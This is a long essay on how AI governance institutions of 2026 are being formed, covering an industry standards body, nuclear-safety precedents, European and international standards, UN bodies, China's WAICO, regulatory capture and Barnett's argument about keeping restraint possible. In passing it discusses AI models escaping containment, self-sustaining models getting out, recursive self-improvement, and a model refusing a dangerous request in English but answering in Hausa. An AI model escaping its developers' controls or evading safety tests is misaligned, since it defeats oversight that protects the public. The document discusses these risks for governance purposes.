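American nuclear power offers a more hopeful precedent. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and by December the utilities had opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. The accident opened a sensitive period in an established industry, since many of the utilities were decades old and the country's first full-scale commercial nuclear plant had started up in 1957.

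INPO's inspectors, who include staff from other companies' plants, evaluate each site about every two years and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn at an annual meeting how they compare with their peers. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums, so poor grades can also cost a company money.

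The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up this peer pressure with the power to shut a plant. Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows why that power matters. INPO criticised it for years with little effect while it was making money. In March 1987 the commission ordered it to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO's president then sent the utility's directors a scathing assessment of its management. This time the pressure worked, and the utility's top executives soon left.

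The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because utilities feared that an accident at one plant could close every plant. Amodei's response to the Hugging Face break-in suggests that some AI company leaders now have a similar fear. But the break-in did little economic damage, while Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor and nearly bankrupted its owner.

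The utilities also had less to lose by cooperating. Most had a local monopoly, so they didn't lose customers by being careful, and their engineers could share what went wrong at their plants. But if a lab holds back a finished model for 30 days, its customers can switch to a rival right away. SAFA's reported plan also doesn't include an insurer or a regulator in the roles that made INPO effective, although either could be added later.

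SAFA would most plausibly gain force through legislation. Two of the three main federal bills would rely on independent organisations to verify models, and someone will have to decide what makes a verifier competent. If SAFA has already published qualifications for auditors, officials short of time may adopt them. Its rules could then bind companies that had no part in writing them, so outsiders have good reason to read its first drafts even while it has no power.

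### Why are Europe's standards so late?

Europe's main AI standards come from a committee called JTC 21. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are national standards bodies, set it up in 2021. In May 2023 the European Commission asked them for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by the end of April 2025. In October 2025 the organisations were aiming to deliver them in the last quarter of 2026, as much as 20 months late. The delay is partly why the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

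The standards are late for several reasons. The Commission requested them more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee started work while legislators were still changing the requirements. The committee could not copy existing international standards, because those mostly help an organisation manage risks to itself, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the experts also have other jobs, and they need broad agreement before a draft can advance.

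Anyone who wants to help write a draft normally joins through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. Some charge fees, and all expect members to attend many meetings. An American company can take part through a European office. Groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses can attend and comment but cannot vote. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half of the committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies.

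Once the experts agree on a draft, the national bodies publish it for comment and vote on it, with larger countries' votes counting for more. The committee answers the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again on the final text. The Commission then decides whether the standard is good enough to cite in the Official Journal. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a delayed AI standard could skip the second vote if it passed the first, and assigned small groups to finish the hardest drafts. Skipping the second vote should help companies waiting for guidance, but it also removes one of the last chances to object.

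JTC 21 matters less to frontier labs now than it might later. The 2023 request covered high-risk systems, and the AI Act lets developers of general-purpose models rely on the EU's Code of Practice until a harmonised standard for those models is published. If the Commission requests one, the committee could rewrite much of what the code's independent chairs negotiated, with company employees doing much more of the drafting.

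### Standards that China and America both vote on

The international AI standards committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, was set up in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote, and both the United States and China take part. An American organisation provides the secretariat, which manages the committee's work.

A draft international standard is approved if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 40 participating countries vote, with 28 in favour and 12 against, the draft meets the first requirement with 70 per cent support but fails the second because 30 per cent are against. Just over a quarter of the voters can therefore block a standard, so a draft that would seriously inconvenience several large countries has to be revised or delayed.

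The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It covers how an organisation should manage AI, including assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and auditing itself, but does not specify how safe a model must be. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned a certificate under the standard. This is evidence of orderly management, but very little evidence about whether any version of Claude is dangerous.

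Frontier AI is hard to standardise through a process like this. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, find a great deal of ambiguity about what should be standardised for advanced AI, when, and by whom. ISO's usual schedule also allows three years for a standard. Hassabis wants to revise his standards body's tests every three months at first, so it could change them a dozen times before SC 42 published one standard.

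SC 42 can still influence faster bodies, because world trade rules generally require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Outsiders can also compare the labs' own safety policies with its work on risk management, as *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) does in detail. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that government institutes are well placed to add technical knowledge. They could send staff to the drafting groups without waiting for a new organisation.

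### Should the labs write their own rules?

In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who will write them. His company competes with SAFA's founders, so he has an interest too, but his argument is supported by the fact that a fixed assessment cost would burden small companies more. If assessments cost each company $20 million a year, that would be 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's current annualized revenue of about $67 billion, but 20 per cent of the revenue of a rival that takes in $100 million.

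Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most startups and universities. The exemption would not protect a small company whose next model was about to reach the frontier, just when the standards body's founders would have most reason to want it slowed. Developers of open models can't recall a model after releasing it, so they might be unable to follow a rule that required them to fix problems after release, even if Google could do so routinely.

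Other critics worry that the rules will be too weak for everybody. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants a way to ensure that labs' decisions serve the public interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare company-funded evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms whose securities they rated. Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting with voluntary rules, but wanted independent audits of compliance and a precise plan for making the rules mandatory.

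One of these complaints implies standards that are too strict and the other implies standards that are too lax, but the same body could produce both. Its founders could require expensive paperwork that they already do and leave out any test that their next model might fail.

The main argument for having the labs write standards is that nobody else can. They employ most of the people who know how to test the newest models, and they control access to those models. A government committee without that access might write a standard for the models of two years ago. Brundage (2026) finds that outsiders lack reliable ways to check whether developers' safety claims are accurate. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former head of AI at the National Security Agency, argues that self-regulation can work if the government and others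 take part.

The argument from expertise is stronger than the argument from access. Good evaluators take years to train, but a legislature could give them access with a single clause, and METR's work inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can use that access. Only the labs can offer access today, because no American law requires them to give it to anyone else.

Nguyen and colleagues propose a division of labour that would use the labs' expertise and limit their control. People paid entirely with non-industry money would define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would pay for shared testing equipment, and independent institutions would run the tests. Each lab would also commit its money and models together for several years, so that it could not punish a critical finding by quietly withdrawing either. Nguyen and colleagues also want seats for allied governments and public interest groups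 from the start.

SAFA's founders could easily adopt most of this before the launch, but would find it much harder to give up control after a few years of running the body. Outsiders have no right to see the charter or comment on it, so someone with a better idea has to know a member of SAFA's working group. By contrast, a volunteer in Berlin can apply to help draft a European standard, though it may take years to finish.

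## Are international AI institutions still open to shaping?

A volunteer can join a European standards committee, but the members of most international institutions are governments. An outsider who wants to shape one usually has to persuade a foreign ministry or be one of the few experts governments appoint. Some of the institutions that deal with AI are so new that they have not settled their procedures, and none of them can yet compel a frontier lab to do anything.

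### What exists and what is only proposed

| Institution | Stage | Who takes part | Task | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | At work, with one report published | 40 scientists | Summarise the evidence each year | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | First session in July 2026 | All 193 UN members | Discuss how to govern AI | None |
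| Network of national AI safety institutes | At work since November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at launch | Develop and compare tests of models | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Treaty signed in July 2026 | 38 founding members | Spread AI technology and coordinate rules | Its council can take decisions, but has no inspectors |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024 | European and other states | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binds states that ratify it, once five have |
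| Register of containment failures | Proposed by scientists | Undecided | Record cases of AI escaping its developers' controls | Undecided |
| Technology stability board | Suggested by a Canadian minister | Undecided | Regulate the testing and release of models | Undecided |

The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's scientists serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not recommend policies. The Assembly appointed the first 40 in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that the UN convened all its members in Geneva in July for the dialogue, with the panel's first report to inform them. *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), calls it the first meeting of the whole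 UN dedicated to AI governance. The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) is less impressed, because neither body can make binding law and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

The seats on the UN's scientific panel on AI are filled until about 2029, but the panel can still choose what to study. The second UN dialogue on AI governance is due in New York in 2027. The General Assembly is due to review the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that led to both the panel and the dialogue, in the session that opens that September. That review is probably the best chance to change what they do.

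Ten countries and the EU agreed to launch an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Digiworld's *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network has no treaty, and each member pays for its own institute. Members have tested the same models to see whether evaluators in different countries get the same results. In December 2025, thirteen months after the network started work, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped the word "safety", as the American institute's had earlier that year. The tests may not have changed much, but members can clearly change the network's stated purpose in a single meeting.

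The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has finished an AI treaty, but Magliveras reports that by August 2026 fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it. Governments may also decide for themselves how to apply it to private companies, so even ratification might change little for a lab.

### What China's new organisation has left open

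China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Brazil and others, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more signed at the end of July. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) put the total at 38 in November.

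WAICO exists mainly to spread AI. The treaty tasks it with matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, helping members build expertise, encouraging open-source development, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. It is also meant to address AI's risks. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposed a WAICO that would monitor compliance with safety standards, but the functions Magliveras lists from the signed treaty do not include monitoring. He thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles if its members wanted them.

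The treaty takes effect after three ratifications. China was the first country to ratify, and its legislature approved the treaty on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Magliveras worries about what could happen if only two other countries ratify soon. WAICO's council needs two-thirds of its members for a quorum. It decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. With three members, two would make a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone. With all 38 as members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 of those 26 votes would be enough if nobody abstained.

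Those early decisions could last, because the treaty leaves a lot for the council to settle. It must write its rules of procedure, including the powers of its chair, and set each member's annual contribution. It can also create working groups and admit observers from countries that have not joined, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. WAICO may accept money from companies and individuals if the council approves and the gift does not distort its work. A strict rule on such gifts would be easier to adopt before any company has offered one than after a company has started paying for a popular training programme.

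An official in Nairobi or Brasília is therefore much better placed to shape WAICO than an expert in London or Washington. Any state can apply to join, but one that waits until 2030 will have to accept the existing rules or persuade other members to change them. China's influence will be hard to match in any case, because it hosts the organisation and Magliveras describes WAICO as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out.

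### What the appeals of autumn 2026 asked for

After the Hugging Face break-in, governments, scientists and the labs asked for stronger international control of AI. On 22 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, 21 countries and the EU called for stronger oversight of the most powerful systems. The group included Canada and the Netherlands but not the United States or China, as The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported. BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) noted that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the time.

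The next day France convened the Security Council to hear from Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that both chief executives asked governments for safeguards and for a guarantee that no one company or country would hold all the power of AI. More specifically, Amodei wanted governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what a model can do, and to set common standards for testing and for the risks of misuse and losing control.

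Bengio asked for much more. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe before training it, and again before releasing it. They would also need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to report every security incident under a shared definition. He also rejected the claim that competition prevents labs from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

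The American and Chinese replies made these proposals unlikely to succeed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control did not justify constraining AI with new global governance. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against dividing the world into technological camps and promoted open-source models. Both countries can veto Security Council resolutions, so either can block proposals it dislikes in the only UN body that can bind every government.

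Amodei's request on biological weapons has the best chance at the UN Security Council because it has a precedent. In 2004 the Council ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. All five permanent members voted for that resolution, which restricted groups that none of them wanted to arm. The same reasoning would apply to a rule against models that help such groups. A licence for every frontier model has less chance because it would directly restrict American and Chinese companies.

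On 13 October more than 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter with a narrower aim. The letter mostly describes a register of incidents, although Nichols (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, calls the proposed body a regulator. Developers would report every security incident in which a model escaped containment, and the reports would eventually become public. The body would also standardise methods for containing models. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a stronger body, the technology stability board, which would regulate testing and release as well as collect reports.

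The appeals have led to more diplomacy but no new institution. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 group of large economies when Britain leads it in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), in which governments reaffirmed a "common responsibility" to build AI that is safe and widely available. An earlier campaign is about to miss its deadline, which is less than four weeks away. In 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026, "before the window for meaningful intervention closes".

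### The Baruch Plan, which founded nothing

Governments faced a similar choice in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. That June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest of the nuclear industry. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. No country could use its Security Council veto to block punishment for violations.

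The Soviet Union instead wanted countries to ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange controls later. It also refused to give up its veto. In December the commission backed Baruch's approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Hardly anything about the control of atomic energy was fixed in 1946, and Baruch could propose almost any institution he liked. That openness was of little use because the two governments that mattered, the United States and the Soviet Union, disagreed over who should give up power first, and better drafting probably could not have settled that. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, governments had no working agency to strengthen in response.

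### How Iraq changed the atomic agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency had a far more modest task when it began in 1957. President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the founders created the agency to spread that technology and check that nobody used its help to make weapons. At first its inspectors could visit only projects that the agency had assisted or that governments had volunteered.

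The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, greatly extended the reach of international nuclear inspectors. Countries without nuclear weapons that joined had to accept inspection of all their nuclear material, but in practice the inspectors mostly checked what each government had declared. Iraq had joined, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that it had been running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha.

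In 1992 the agency's board reaffirmed that inspectors could demand to see undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, under which governments give inspectors much more information and let them into more places at short notice. The shock led to changes within six years that had not happened in the previous 34. But each country decides whether to accept the protocol. Iran, for example, signed it in 2003 but never ratified it.

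Much of the founding design survived the shock. The agency still promotes the technology it polices, and still depends on governments' consent. Its board has been even harder to change than its inspections. In 1999 members agreed to enlarge the board from 35 seats to 43, but more than 25 years later too few governments had ratified the change for it to take effect.

WAICO's founders have made a similar choice by putting the spread of technology first. That could make members reluctant to police one another, but the offer of technology also gives governments a reason to join. The atomic agency had members, laboratories and trained inspectors in 1991 partly because it had spent decades offering countries technology they wanted.

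Two cases can't establish how often weak institutions grow stronger, and Iraq was unusual because it had just lost a war and the Security Council forced it to admit inspectors. Governments can also plan a revision without waiting for a disaster. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but traded some control for the benefits of an international organisation, Intelsat. The founding agreements of 1964 were explicitly temporary, and the permanent ones that replaced them in 1973 reduced American control. WAICO's members could also set a date for revising their agreement.

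### Who was missing at the founding

African governments have had little part in the institutions that work on the dangers of frontier AI. Kenya is the only African member of the safety-institute network. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) graded how much attention African speeches, statements and AI strategies gave to development and to safety. They covered 35 speeches and statements from ten governments and the African Union, and AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union.

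All 14 strategies put a high emphasis on development. Only Morocco's and Nigeria's put a high emphasis on safety, and six countries' strategies put a low emphasis on it. The dangers mentioned across the 14 were mostly disinformation, bias, job losses and threats to privacy. Hardly any dealt in depth with the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable systems.

These grades are the researchers' own judgements, and a strategy may be a poor guide to what a government does. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well on safety, while its leaders' speeches scored low. Still, the grades suggest that an invitation to the network would not be enough. Governments would also need a reason to care about frontier risks, and staff who could argue about them. Iluobe and Selvan accept that poor countries have urgent needs, but reply that AI is already causing some harms and that dependence on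 foreign technology is growing.

Iluobe and Selvan also warn of path dependence in infrastructure, standards and governance. For example, they cite research finding that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African countries, which have different infrastructure and many more languages. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Hausa. A test that leaves out Hausa would miss the problem. By the time Nigeria joined the network, evaluators might have years of results from that test and be reluctant to make them obsolete by changing it.

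Latecomers also need the consent of members who would lose influence by admitting them on equal terms. A reform of the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, meant partly to give underrepresented regions more seats, has stalled. Founders seldom face this obstacle because nobody holds the seats yet.

WAICO has done much better on attendance. At least 13 African countries are among its founders, including Togo, Sudan and Tanzania, which signed in July. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". But the African countries signed a treaty that China had promoted, and their influence will depend on whether they send people who can draft rules and chair working groups. Kenya has joined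 both WAICO and the safety-institute network, so it could bring the network's testing methods to WAICO, which has none yet.

The other large gap is between the two countries with the most advanced AI companies. The United States is outside WAICO and China is outside the safety-institute network, so even an excellent rule from either body could leave one of them out.

### Are they open only because they are weak?

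Events in 2026 give a good deal of support to the sceptical view that governments let outsiders shape these institutions because nothing important happens there. In February the United States and China were among 86 countries that signed a declaration in New Delhi calling for trustworthy AI. The declaration contained no binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement*. Seven months later, neither the United States nor China joined the 21 countries that asked for stronger oversight.

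A weak institution can still be hard to shape. The Council of Europe's convention does not bind anyone yet, but its text has been closed since negotiators finished it in 2024. The UN panel has no power over anyone either, but scientists who missed the first selection must wait for the next. WAICO's main text is also settled. The remaining openings are fairly specific, such as a topic for the panel's next report, a WAICO rule on gifts, or a country's decision about how to apply the convention to companies.

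Voting rules are among the hardest of these features to get right, because the rule that attracts small countries can repel large ones. Forethought's overview gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which governments designed to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining before such mining was possible. Without weighted voting, they failed to get the United States to join, and it is still not a member. ITER, an international project to develop fusion power, has weighted votes, and its members include the United States, China, Russia and India. The EU has 45 per cent of the votes, and no other member has more than about 10. An AI institution built like ITER might attract both the United States and China, but a small country such as Togo would have almost no say.

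The most promising work may be on measures that require no transfer of power. Bengio and the 400 scientists both want developers to report incidents consistently. California and the EU already require some reports, and a common definition of an incident would let officials compare them. A few experts could draft one in months, and the UN panel or the safety-institute network could publish it without a treaty.

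The atomic agency did something very similar in 1985, when it published voluntary guidelines on which nuclear accidents governments should report to their neighbours. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Negotiators then used the guidelines as the starting point for a treaty that made reporting compulsory, which took effect six months after the explosion.

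## Does shaping a young body matter if the labs hold the power and time is short?

The nuclear guidelines of 1985 became a treaty because, after the disaster that followed, governments were willing to negotiate and had enough time to do so. A young AI body may not get the same chance. Sceptics argue that these bodies are open to outside influence only because they are weak. They add that the bodies depend on the labs for access, expertise and staff, and that even a good body may act too late.

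### Weak bodies and ideas that wait

People fight hardest over institutions that can hurt them, so a body usually becomes harder to shape as it gains power. For now, the labs hold most of the power over frontier AI and face few outside checks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) compares several ways of governing AI and rates the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest in design. The labs define safety, test themselves against their own definition and interpret the results. If a lab's internal rules fail, or the people who upheld them leave, nobody outside takes over.

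A sceptic could take this finding as a reason for worried people to focus on the labs, which hold the power. It is also a reason to build institutions outside the labs, because a rule that only a lab enforces is useless once the lab stops caring about it.

A defeated proposal can be revived when the politics change, as happened in California. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he revived this "kill switch" in September 2026, after alarming incidents with AI agents. It then became part of the state's November recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

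A young body's present weakness therefore matters less than its chance of becoming strong while keeping its early features. Some campaigners are trying to improve that chance. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate to ensure that any federal law lets the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards. They called this a minimum, because companies decide what to disclose when transparency is voluntary. Their priority makes sense, since a power left out of the founding law is hard to add later.

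A strong regulator could also abuse its power, a danger that proposals for AI regulation seldom discuss. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that such a regulator could use safety reports to spy on the labs' capabilities, force them to help intelligence agencies, or punish a lab that had fallen out of political favour. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. Legislators will find it easiest to limit how officials may use the labs' information before any official relies on it.

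### Who teaches the regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it regulates, under that industry's influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make it more likely: fast innovation, companies that know much more than officials, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI has all three. Legislators who realise how little they know about AI ask the people who know most for help, and many of those people work for the companies.

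*From Principles to Rules* (2024) accepts that regulators will need to depend somewhat on developers to get started. It would make developers responsible for finding good safety practices, and let regulators draw on the developers' knowledge while hiring their own experts. The American and British AI safety institutes began in a similar way, getting private access to new models before release by building good relations with the leading companies, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). An institute that depends on the companies' goodwill has a reason to avoid offending them. One remedy is to have such institutes advise a separate regulator, but then the officials with legal power may lack the experts they need to use it.

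Charities can have the same problem, so moving work out of a lab does not by itself make it independent of the lab. In November 2026 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks signed a public statement that called Anthropic's safety branding misleading. Hashim and colleagues quote him as saying that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with the statement but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. He concluded that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely" captured the groups meant to hold it accountable. This is one critic's account of private conversations, and some groups may not have signed because they disliked the statement.

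Aviation shows that depending on industry can weaken a regulator, but also that legal power still matters. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. When the 737 MAX was certified, FAA staff did not fully understand software that was later involved in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, later than China and the European Union. In 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the Boeing employees who act on its behalf. Dependence on Boeing had made the FAA slow and badly informed, but the agency could still ground every 737 MAX in the country, a power no Boeing safety engineer had.

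*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* suggests several protections against capture: a waiting period before officials can join a lab, disclosure of private meetings, rule-making panels with members from outside the industry, and machine-learning experts on the regulator's own staff. The first three are easy to adopt in a regulator's first year. A waiting period, for example, is easy to put in the first contracts but much harder to impose on officials who already have an offer from a lab. The experts are expensive, but a legislature that won't pay for them leaves the regulator dependent on the labs for expertise.

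### Collingridge's dilemma

People who shape an institution early also know less about what it will have to deal with. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described this problem in technology in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still control it, but they cannot know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

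Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which was about ways round it. He advised governments to keep several options alive and to prefer decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. He also listed four signs that a technology will be hard to correct: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He drew these from cases such as nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, and the largest AI data centres also have all four.

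Another of his ideas, the "hedging circle", fits the labs even better. Energy planners forecast generous growth in demand and built power stations to meet it. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, so the forecast came true. A lab that leases computing power based on the revenue it expects in 2030 likewise has to find that revenue.

For a new regulator, Collingridge's advice favours rules that do little damage if they turn out to be wrong. A duty to report incidents is easy to correct. A detailed test written in 2027 could be useless a year later but hard to drop, because auditors would by then depend on it for income. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, gives early regulation of cyberspace as an example of officials overreaching.

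Waiting to learn more carries its own risk. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when harm spreads quickly through a connected system, an early response based on poor information may work where a later, better-informed one would fail. Since rules that are easy to correct are also easy to weaken, a sensible compromise is to make the regulator's access to information hard to take away and its technical rules easy to revise. The regulator would then learn more each year and could act on what it learned.

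### What governments could lose

Some things may be impossible to correct later. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so in future. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He starts from a possible agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train, and inspect one another.

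The plan focuses on training because it is the easiest stage to detect. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch small clusters as well. They could not rely on a promise to delete it, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted.

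Barnett describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this option, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments cannot find existing chips, or cannot track new ones | Developers learn to fool the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms need less computing, or new methods make training limits obsolete | Developers train across many small sites, or research restrictions fail | |
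| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, its weights get out, or a model that can survive without human help gets out | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI, or geopolitical changes make agreement harder | AI companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or nobody deters cheating |

Barnett considers the influence of AI companies reversible. Voters can turn against a company and legislators can stop listening to it, but nobody can undo the discovery of a more efficient algorithm. On this view, the labs' political power is dangerous mainly because of the irreversible things they might do while they have it.

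Better algorithms can quickly make a rule based on training compute out of date. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations to train today. In two years, at the slow rate, it would take about 10^25, which is the European Union's threshold for extra duties. At the fast rate, it would take about 3 × 10^22, less than a three-hundredth of that threshold.

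His recommendations are meant to keep restraint possible without requiring it now. Governments would locate existing chips and require new ones to report their location. They would use export controls to keep chip manufacturing in a few places, and fund monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use even if a hostile state tampers with it. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips, perhaps with resident inspectors to check. The United States and China would start sharing information, such as the locations of their large data centres. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, because Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under them despite deep distrust.

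Most of this work belongs to export-control offices, chip designers and diplomats, who get less attention than a new AI regulator. Some of it may be politically easier than usual. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December, members of Congress from both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. That makes this an especially good time for a legislator to propose requiring chips to report their location.

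Barnett argues that governments should act early because they may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it. That is true, but it was just as true in 2020, so the case for acting in 2027 has to rest on the trends he cites, such as the spread of chips and the automation of AI research. His plan also needs almost complete control over large-scale training. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that no system will achieve absolute control of AI development, and would accept "a modicum of order". If that is the most governments can get, some of Barnett's measures would still be useful, particularly the reports on capabilities, but they would not preserve the option he cares about most.

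### Can legislators act in time?

On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the window for Congress to act on AI before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". They were right about the period before the elections, but within eleven weeks members had published three bills to regulate frontier models, all stronger in important ways than what came before. Legislative windows often close because of scheduled events such as elections and reopen once those events have passed.

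The bigger worry is that time is short. Paul Christiano, the researcher who observes OpenAI's board, has put the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third. *Policy can still work on short timelines*, a November article by Hashim and colleagues, says such fears have led some people in AI safety to give up on legislation, which it calls defeatist and premature. It rates the chances of a federal law within months as poor but far from zero, and notes that more members of Congress are calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. It considers state laws the most promising route. California legislators, for instance, could pass a law early in 2027 limiting the share of computing that labs use for research and development.

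Giving up on governments would also leave people with a worse plan. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom the article quotes, thinks that many people around San Francisco underestimate how fast Congress can act. If Congress is too slow, she says, they can only try to persuade the companies to pace themselves, which she considers a terrible plan.

Congress has moved fast before. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to rescue the banks. The House rejected the plan nine days later, but after markets fell it passed the plan, four days after the first vote. However, the Treasury already existed and could start spending at once, whereas a new AI regulator would have to hire people and write rules.

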